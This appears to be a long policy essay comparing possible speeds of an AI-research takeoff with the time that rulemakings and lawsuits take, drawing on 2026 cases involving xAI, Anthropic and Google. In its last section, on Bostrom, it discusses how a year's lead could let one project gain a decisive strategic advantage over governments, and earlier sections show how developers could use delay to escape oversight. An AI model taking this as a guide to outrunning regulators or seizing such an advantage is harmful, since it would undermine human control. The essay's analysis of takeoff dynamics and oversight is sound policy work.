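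This reply is convincing for a good reporting law but weaker for existing ones. Chan and colleagues say that current mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies should measure. Officials would lose less from a year without vague reports than from a year without specific ones. Some companies also publish figures voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its 26%, so officials have some information without mandatory reports, although a company can stop publishing whenever it likes.

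Delaying the rewritten FRONTIER Act's disclosure and audit duties for AI-driven research would matter more. If the bill passes in mid-2027 and gives developers a year to comply, those duties would begin in mid-2028. Chan and colleagues note that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI systems will by then be able to do research projects that take people months. A developer could delay the duties until mid-2029 without defeating the bill, by persuading Congress to allow two years for compliance instead of one.

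## How fast a takeoff might run, measured against legal procedures

A year's delay matters more the further AI research gets in that year. Researchers mostly estimate this from r, the returns to research effort, which they calculate from the progress past research produced. The estimates are rough, but they make it possible to measure a rulemaking and a takeoff in the same units.

### Returns to research effort

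r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

In the simplest case, where researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The AI workforce doubles along with the software, so it supplies effort twice as fast. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times the effort, and the larger workforce finishes it in 71% of the time the last one took. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice the effort and the same amount of time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the effort and twice as long, so progress slows.

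Chan and colleagues take their figures from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The central estimates average λ = 1.40 (how much extra labour helps) and β = 1.01 (how fast improvements get harder), which gives an r of about 1.39.

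With those averages, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by 31%. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and after nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total (the year and a half mentioned earlier), the pace is more than ten times its starting level. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation holds r constant and ignores shortages of computing power and data. It also starts from today's pace, although millions of new AI researchers might raise that pace immediately.

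The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. They also rely on a crude measure of the number of researchers, which is how many people publish papers in a field. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make r too low.

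The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. The standard growth model, as described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), caps λ at 1 because people working at the same time get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

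A newer estimate of r is less favorable to a fast takeoff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. AI can do the same research tasks with less computing power (efficiency), or it can take over tasks that only people could do before (capability). In his model neither can replace the other, because the remaining human tasks are still a bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks if only capability does.

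Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both have returns above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

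Researchers disagree widely about that growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year for the main training run of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. The table uses Chan and colleagues' equation to show how much the inputs matter. In the rows where r varies, β stays at 1.01.

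| Input changed | Time from full automation to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| r of 1.9 | 9 months |
| r of 1.2 | 31 months |
| r of 1.07, Tadepalli's efficiency estimate | About 7 years |
| λ of 1, with r still 1.39 | 23 months |
| Efficiency at first grows tenfold a year | 14 months |
| Efficiency at first grows threefold a year | 29 months |

The row for r = 1.07 mixes two models, so it is only an illustration. Still, an r slightly above 1 could produce an acceleration that lasts longer than most rulemakings. Evidence that r exceeds 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that law would be too slow.

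### Legal procedures on the same curve

The solution to Chan and colleagues' equation gives a pace multiplier of 1/(1 − t/T) at time t after full automation, where T is the time at which the formula gives an infinite pace. Accumulated progress, measured as the time it would have taken at the old pace, is −T ln(1 − t/T). The pace is twice the original when t is half of T and ten times the original when t is nine-tenths of T.

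Their numbers imply a T of about 19 months. If T is rounded to 20 months (5/3 years), the pace reaches tenfold at exactly 18 months. The rounding matters far less than the uncertainty in r. A faster curve that reaches tenfold in six months has a T of 6.7 months. Real progress can't become infinite, so the table below caps the pace at tenfold.

The comparison uses three durations: the 401-day median for major federal rules, 461 days with the usual 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect, and 39 days for a court to rule on a preliminary injunction. The next section covers court times.

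| Procedure | Start | Slower curve: pace at the end | Slower curve: progress since full automation | Faster curve: pace at the end | Faster curve: progress since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction ruling, 39 days | Full automation | 1.07 | 40 days | 1.24 | 43 days |
| Rulemaking, 401 days | Full automation | 2.9 | 1.8 years | 10 | 7.3 years |
| Rulemaking and wait, 461 days | Full automation | 4.1 | 2.4 years | 10 | 8.9 years |
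| Injunction ruling, 39 days | A year earlier | 1 | None | 1 | None |
| Rulemaking, 401 days | A year earlier | 1.06 | 37 days | 1.22 | 40 days |
| Rulemaking and wait, 461 days | A year earlier | 1.19 | 3.4 months | 1.9 | 4.3 months |

These numbers come from a model, and nobody has observed a takeoff to check it against. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single entry.

A court that hears a case at the start of the takeoff would be fast enough on either curve. Even on the faster one, only about four days' worth of extra progress would occur in the 39 days before its ruling. If the case began once progress had reached ten times its starting pace, more than a year's worth would occur in those 39 days. A plaintiff therefore has a strong reason to sue early, but may have little evidence of harm at that point.

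Starting a rulemaking a year earlier matters more than which curve is right. On the slower curve, the earlier start cuts the research progress made before the final rule from 1.8 years' worth to about five weeks' worth. But that assumes the rule takes the median 401 days, and half of the rules took longer. Even with a year's head start, a rule that took 2.4 years, the mean that Public Citizen found, would be finished when research was running at about six times its old pace.

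As the takeoff goes on, more AI progress happens during a fixed waiting period. On the slower curve, the 60 days between publication and effect bring almost seven months' worth of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from the pandemic, when the Food and Drug Administration's advisers met on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At a tenfold pace, five months' worth of AI progress would happen in that time.

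The same arithmetic can estimate how much progress a developer gains by delaying a rule for a year. Suppose the rule limits automated research and would have become binding on the day of full automation. On the slower curve, the developer gains about 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace, close to the earlier estimate. On the faster curve, it gains more than six years' worth. These figures don't cover how much a rival would gain in the same year.

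### Why a takeoff might run slower

Twenty million AI researchers would need computing power for their experiments. If better thinking can replace experiments, the extra researchers would speed up progress even with the chips a company already has; otherwise, they would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra labour can make up for scarce computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but adding labour eventually achieves almost nothing if it is below 1.

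*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

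Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Experiments near the scale of the largest models need more computing power as those models grow, so a company can own many more chips without being able to run many more of these experiments. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of about zero, meaning that extra researchers would be useless without more experiments. A software-only explosion would then require conditions in which human researchers alone could have set one off, which they find fairly implausible.

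Both results come from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year. In the second version, this implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The study therefore shows that the result depends heavily on how large useful experiments must be, but it doesn't establish that size. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments.

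If large experiments turn out to be necessary, the supply of chips will limit the takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Today's pace of progress already depends on such growth, so the pace multiplier might not rise far above 1. Governments would also have more ways to intervene, since data centers need land, power and permits. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

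Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research has many tasks that can be checked this way, so a data shortage might slow progress in a field like biology more than it slows the research loop.

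Training runs of three months or more also limit the speed of a takeoff. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. If it has a minimum, a developer can complete only a limited number of improvements in any period, and progress can't become infinitely fast. He thinks AI could plausibly shorten the loop as far as possible, after which progress would continue at a steady but much faster rate until the technology nears its limits.

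If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it improves about 1.6-fold in three months. At ten times that pace, it would improve about a hundredfold in the same period. To keep up that pace if every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, each run would have to deliver a hundredfold gain. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training existing models further, and more efficient methods shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

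This is a good reason to doubt the steepest part of the curve, but it doesn't help legislators much. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speedup would still produce a decade of progress every year. On the slower curve, a median rulemaking that began at full automation would end before the speedup reached tenfold, so capping it there wouldn't change the result for that rulemaking.

A takeoff might also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then depend on the parts of the work where AI helps less. Officials who saw only the first few months might respond as if a full takeoff were under way.

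### How much research has sped up so far

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each additional point made a company's research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15% to meet that threshold.

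The actual gain has probably been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

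This is consistent with an r above 1. Chan and colleagues use r to work out what would happen after full automation, whereas Cunningham and colleagues look at companies that still depend on people for much of their research. The 9% is also an average over more than a year of new models, and Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been rising.

The 15% threshold depends on the same uncertain efficiency figure as the estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, while effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported 9%. Their finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but new data could easily overturn it.

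Other measurements show AI helping with research, without showing how much faster research is going:

- In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.
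- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

All of these are self-reports, and the last three come from companies that sell the models. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily make models improve proportionally faster. A 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, although it tested much older models.

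METR's time horizons give a longer trend. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Tadepalli puts the doubling time at four to seven months. Over two years, time horizons would grow 256-fold if they doubled every three months, but only about 11-fold if they doubled every seven.

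The measure is becoming less useful as models improve. METR says its current tasks can't measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Ord also compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A model that never failed on METR's kind of task would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas. A longer horizon suggests full automation is closer, but it doesn't indicate how fast research would go afterwards.

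Forecasters disagree, partly because they are answering different questions. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028.

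A person could agree with both Clark and the superforecasters by expecting full automation soon but little acceleration from it. The METR forecasts also predate most of the evidence from 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more confident and calls its scenario of a century's progress within a decade likely.

Even the 8% might be enough for a legislator to justify a conditional rule that imposes little burden until research speeds up. It would be a weaker argument for limiting research now.

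### Warning time

People outside AI companies can see that AI is getting better at research. They can test released models, and some companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These signs have been public for more than a year, which is enough time to draft a rule. But they don't show when full automation will happen, or whether research will speed up when it does.

The better evidence is mostly inside the companies.

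| Sign | Who can see it | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of released models | Anyone, after release | How capable the company's models were some time earlier |
| Share of research done by AI | The company, and others if it publishes the figure | How close full automation is |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Mainly the company | Whether progress is speeding up |
| Division of computing power between experiments and AI researchers | Mainly the company | Whether a shortage of experiments is holding back research |
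| Generation time | Mainly the company | How much further the feedback loop could shorten |

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on running AI researchers. Estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are also uncertain, which makes it hard for outsiders to calculate recent efficiency growth. They often can't tell whether a better model came from better algorithms or more chips.

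The wider economy would give poor warning of a fast takeoff. AI could speed up its own development without becoming much more useful elsewhere, because running a business involves many tasks that are harder to check than code. Research inside AI companies has changed a great deal over the past three years, but in a survey Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in that time.

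The amount of warning an internal measurement would give depends on the curve. On the slower curve, the pace doubles ten months after full automation and reaches ten times its old level eight months later. On the faster curve, it doubles after a little over three months and reaches ten times its old level less than three months after that. On either curve, an ordinary rulemaking that began only once the pace had doubled could not finish before the tenfold increase.

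A conditional rule could do better. In the earlier example, a pause took effect 26 weeks after measurement began if the agency relied on quarterly reports, and six weeks after if an auditor worked inside the company. Suppose measurement begins when the pace reaches 2:

| Version of the rule | Pace when the pause begins, slower curve | Pace when the pause begins, faster curve |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports, 26 weeks | 5.0 | 10 |
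| Embedded auditor, 6 weeks | 2.3 | 3.4 |

With quarterly reporting, officials would have about two months before the tenfold pace on the slower curve, and no time on the faster one. An auditor inside the company would make a timely pause possible on either curve, if Congress had already passed the rule and no court suspended it.

Even with good access, officials could not be sure whether they were seeing an explosion. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule one out without strong assumptions about what happens next. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could be the start of a runaway process or of a fast one that later levels off. Tadepalli's efficiency estimate also puts r close to 1, where small errors matter a great deal.

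A rule that depends on the current pace of research avoids part of this problem, because the agency only has to measure that pace, not predict whether it will keep accelerating. Ord also suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers. If a company cut its generation time from three months to one, officials would know that it could now complete three rounds of improvement between quarterly reports.

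## How long courts take, and whom the wait favours

A rule that could start a pause within weeks would have no effect while a court had it on hold. American courts can impose such holds quickly. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won orders that put two state AI laws on hold, 18 days after it sued in Colorado and 67 days after it sued in Minnesota. By contrast, the Justice Department waited almost five years for a remedy after it sued Google over its search business in October 2020.

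If these cases are typical, courts favor a developer that wants delay, because it can get a rule frozen in weeks while a regulator needs years to change what a company does. But xAI's orders were provisional and the Google remedy came after a full trial, so the cases aren't directly comparable.

### From complaint to final judgment

A lawsuit starts with a complaint. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, and if that fails, the two sides can spend months or years demanding documents and questioning witnesses. The judge then decides the case on the written filings or after a trial, and enters a final judgment, which can include a permanent injunction. The loser normally has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if the federal government is a party.

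The median federal civil case in the US takes roughly a year or less, according to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, but most of those cases settle or are dismissed. Civil cases that go to trial have recently taken a median of close to three years. An appeal that judges decide typically adds another nine or ten months.

A plaintiff who can't wait for a final judgment can ask for a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. The losing side can immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction, and the appeals court can issue its own injunction or stay the lower court's while it considers the appeal. A rule can therefore go in and out of force before any court has decided whether it is lawful.

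To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win the case and that without the order it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Courts often treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable, which may be one reason xAI relies so heavily on the First Amendment. Federal law requires judges to give these requests priority. If both sides agree to a stay, the plaintiff usually doesn't have to prove any of this.

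### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law forbids companies to let people use AI to turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. It passed the state House by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, and the governor signed it in May 2026. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits images, argued that the law was so broad that it restricted legitimate speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives these dates for the first stage of the case:

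- July 27: xAI sues Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general.
- July 29: xAI asks for a restraining order or a preliminary injunction.
- July 31: Judge Donovan Frank refuses the restraining order.
- August 1: the law takes effect.
- August 19: the judge holds a hearing.
- September 4: he refuses the injunction, and xAI appeals the same day.

Frank refused the restraining order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing, which he said "suggests that harm is not immediate." He relied on the wait again in September, and added that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the public interest favored the state. He didn't discuss whether the company was likely to win its constitutional argument, so after 39 days xAI had a ruling that gave no indication of whether the law was valid.

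On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis gave xAI its injunction, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The appeals judges may have thought that Frank gave the delay too much weight, or that the law was probably unconstitutional, so developers elsewhere can't tell from the order how much suing late will hurt their case.

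The law was in force for 62 days, and it seems to have changed the company's plans in that time. IBTimes UK's *Court Rejects Musk's xAI Bid To Block 'AI Child Porn' Ban* (2026) reports that xAI said it would limit image editing for users in Minnesota to avoid liability. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, so ignoring the law until a court ruled could have been expensive. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

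### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Its requirements were due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In 2025, legislators postponed them to June 30, 2026, after failing to agree on amendments.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined on April 24. Three days later a magistrate judge approved a stay that xAI and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had negotiated. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) sets out its terms. xAI would ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the state's adopting final rules, either under the Act or under any law that replaced it. Weiser would not enforce or investigate until 14 days after the court ruled on that request.

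Weiser gave up little by agreeing, because his office had not begun writing the rules and the legislature was already working on a replacement. The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) notes that a working group the governor had convened proposed a narrower law on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1, and the governor signed it on May 14, with a new effective date of January 1, 2027.

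According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general within 90 days. Companies now mostly have to give people notice, explain unfavorable decisions and offer a human review. The original Act never took effect, although no court found anything wrong with it.

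The April stay also covers the replacement law. Colorado adopted its final rules in the second half of November, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that Weiser still cannot enforce the law until the court rules on any request from xAI. If xAI uses its full 28 days and the judge takes 39 days to rule, as in Minnesota, enforcement could begin around February 2027.

That would be about a month after the law's starting date. The legislature caused the other eleven months of delay, from February 2026 to January 2027. Business groups are asking for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to give companies at least twelve months after the final rules to comply. If the state had agreed, the Chamber would have gained far more time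 from its letter than xAI is likely to gain from the stay.

### California's training-data law

xAI has done worse in California. A law known as AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. The governor signed it on September 28, 2024, and xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect.

The court refused xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026 (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), 65 days after the complaint. The judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown it would probably win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). This was a worse loss than the first one in Minnesota because the judge considered the company's legal argument and found it too weak.

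xAI appealed, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, more than eight months after the refusal. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes. California has been free to enforce the law throughout, so almost a year of litigation has bought xAI no delay at all.

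The appeal could still matter for laws on catastrophic risk. Supporters of AB 2013 who filed a brief in the case warn in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that a win for xAI would be "a roadmap" for challenging every state AI transparency law, including SB 53. The warning is reasonable for laws that require companies to publish information, but a requirement to report confidentially to a regulator may be easier to defend, because the company doesn't have to speak to the public or reveal trade secrets to competitors. The reports that would help officials most in a takeoff could all be confidential.

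### Anthropic and the Defense Department

While xAI challenged state laws, Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department concerns a federal order that took effect before it reached court. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it limited how the department could use its Claude models. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

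The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two challenges on March 9, one in a federal trial court in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington. The San Francisco judge granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later, on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but put the case on a fast schedule.

The courts also reached opposite final rulings. On August 27 the San Francisco court set aside the first designation, because the statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Anthropic had only enforced the terms of its contract. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training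 Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive.

Anthropic had won in one court but was little better off. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, "the government only had to win once". The company has challenged the D.C. Circuit's decision. But if the department issued its removal order within days of the designation, the 180-day deadline for removing the products passed in early September, about three weeks before that court ruled, so even a win there would have come after the deadline.

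Both courts reached a final ruling quickly, in under seven months and without a full trial. Challenges under the second statute go straight to the appeals court, which mainly reviews the department's record. Congress could write the same procedure into a conditional rule to help a frightened government avoid a long trial over what the auditor found.

The D.C. Circuit also held that the department could act first and hear the company's objections later, because it had a legitimate need to act quickly. An official who wanted to halt a dangerous training run would cite this ruling, but it offers only partial support because the case was about what the government and its contractors may buy. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that Anthropic's products aren't even barred from the whole federal government. A judge might demand more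 from an official who wanted to stop a company's research.

### Cases that sought to restrain a company

The Google search case took almost four years to reach a ruling on whether the company had broken the law. The Justice Department and a group of states sued on October 20, 2020, alleging that Google kept an illegal monopoly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. They didn't ask for a preliminary injunction. The trial began in September 2023, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google on August 5, 2024. He then held further hearings to decide on a remedy.

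Mehta announced the remedies on September 2, 2025, four years and ten months after the complaint. He barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years after the complaint, and Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, partly because it gave Google new competition. Google appealed in January 2026.

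Copyright suits against AI developers can be slow too. Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, and a month later they asked for a preliminary injunction to stop it from training on their song lyrics. After a dispute over whether the case belonged in Tennessee, the court there sent it to California in June 2024. In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement that Anthropic would keep its safeguards against reproducing the lyrics. In March 2025 she refused to restrict training, because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm and had not clearly defined which songs the order would cover.

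The publishers waited about 16 months for a ruling on relief they had requested as urgent. Of the requests in these cases, theirs is the closest to asking a court to stop a training run, and it failed partly because money could compensate for the harm. Someone who sued over the risk of catastrophe could easily show that the harm would be irreparable, but would struggle to show that it was likely, since most of the evidence would be inside the company.

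A copyright case may end in a payment. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the company settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion and that the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers past conduct. The payment is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's value, which was more than $900 billion according to reports mentioned by the D.C. Circuit. A developer that expected to win a takeoff would willingly pay such a sum a few years later.

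A long case doesn't always help the defendant, because a smaller company may not survive it. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a start-up with an AI tool for legal research, in May 2020. ROSS closed in early 2021, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. The Rio Times reports that an appeals court ruled against it on September 29, 2026, more than six years after the suit began. Today's frontier developers are rich enough that a long case would probably help them.

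### Whether courts are slower to restrain firms

Courts have also acted quickly to restrain a frontier developer in disputes over product names. IYO, a maker of AI earbuds, sued OpenAI on June 9, 2025, for using the name "io" for a hardware venture, and obtained a restraining order on June 20. Cameo, which sells personal videos from celebrities, sued on October 28, 2025, over a feature called "cameo" in OpenAI's video app. On November 21, a judge ordered OpenAI to stop using the name.

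| Case | Order sought against | Days from suit to first ruling on early relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IYO v. OpenAI | Developer | 11 | Granted |
| Cameo v. OpenAI | Developer | 24 | Granted |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | Developer | About 520 | Refused |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Government | 17 | Granted |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Government | 30 | Refused |
| xAI, Colorado | Government | 18 | Agreed stay |
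| xAI, Minnesota | Government | 4 for the restraining order, 39 for the injunction | Both refused; appeals court granted an injunction after 67 |
| xAI, California | Government | 65 | Refused |

Judges can grant early relief against the government or a firm in weeks, and a final judgment can take years whichever side is suing. In these disputes, judges also refused a good share of the requests to freeze government action. Although the disputes are well known and not a representative sample, they are enough to reject the simplest version of the asymmetry, in which courts freeze rules in weeks but always take years to restrain firms.

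A company that challenges a rule can often rely on legal argument alone, because everyone can read the rule. But a regulator that wants to restrain a company usually has to prove facts with evidence the company holds. A judge would also want much better evidence before ordering a developer to stop its research than before ordering it to rename a product, because stopping research would do the developer far more harm.

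Delay favours the side that can carry on while a case is pending, and that depends largely on which side has to sue. In the Google case the government had to sue, so Google could carry on until the judge ruled. Anthropic had to sue over its designation, so the department could carry on. The government also got its way without going to court in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department.

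Legislators can decide which side the wait favours. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, an emergency order would bind a developer as soon as the government served it, and the developer would have to persuade a judge to lift it. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation but gives California no specific power to halt work on a model. A state that wanted to stop a takeoff under current law would probably have to sue for an injunction and deal with the problems of proof that involves.

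### A lawsuit during a takeoff

Suppose a developer sues to block a limit on automated research when the pace of progress has already doubled. On the slower of the two takeoff curves, about five months' worth of progress at the old pace would occur in 67 days, the time xAI needed in Minnesota. If the limit stayed in force throughout, the developer would lose most of this progress. It would therefore want to sue long before the limit applied, and judges who dislike last-minute requests would give it another reason to do so. An early suit also gives the court time to decide before the takeoff starts, which helps the government if the limit is sound.

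The wait hurts the government more if the developer wins at first. In California, more than eight months passed between the judge's refusal and the hearing of the appeal. If an appeal against an injunction took that long and began when the pace of progress had doubled, the developer would make about three years' worth of progress before the appeals judges heard the arguments. Courts can move much faster when they think a case is urgent, as the D.C. Circuit did with Anthropic, and the government could also ask for an emergency stay. But a mistaken first ruling could still decide whether the limit applied at all during the takeoff.

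An injunction might also cover only the company that asked for it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts generally may not give broader relief than the plaintiffs need. According to AI Challenge Watch, xAI asked the trial court to bar enforcement of Minnesota's law against xAI, so other companies may still have to obey it, although news reports describe the law as on hold. A court that sets aside a federal agency's rule, however, usually frees everyone the rule covered.

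A developer that won an injunction against a pause covering only itself could keep working while its competitors had to stop. The competitors would presumably file the same arguments within days, but if progress were ten times faster than normal, a 39-day wait for a ruling would still put them more than a year of normal progress behind. They could avoid most of that gap by suing at the same time as the first developer.

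## Whether a year's head start would be decisive

A developer that delays a general rule for a year usually delays it for its competitors too, so the delay doesn't in itself give the developer a year's lead over them. Even a year's lead over competitors would not necessarily give it a decisive strategic advantage over governments.

A delay can widen an existing lead, or create one if something holds the competitors back. A court might have freed one company from a rule that still binds the others. A competitor might have received a government order like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, or might have paused by choice, as OpenAI did in August and September 2026. Delaying an American rule could also help American developers as a group against Chinese ones, since the rule would never have bound the Chinese companies.

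### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that a single project could dominate the world. He asks whether the leading project would be far enough ahead of the next one to do this. A faster takeoff makes such a lead more likely. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes the argument for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*.

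A project with a three-month lead will finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest competitor starts, but if takeoff lasts thirty years, several projects will go through it at nearly the same time. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days and moderate if it takes months or years. A twelve-month takeoff, which counts as fast here, is moderate in his terms, and comparing it with a lead of a few months doesn't settle who wins. On the slower of the two curves used earlier, research reaches ten times its old pace after 18 months, so a competitor three months behind would be in its own takeoff for 15 of those months.

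Bostrom thinks the leader could still win in that case. If progress accelerates, a project that started just behind may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. But he also lists things that could narrow the gap, including the spread of ideas and governments regulating or seizing the winner's gains.

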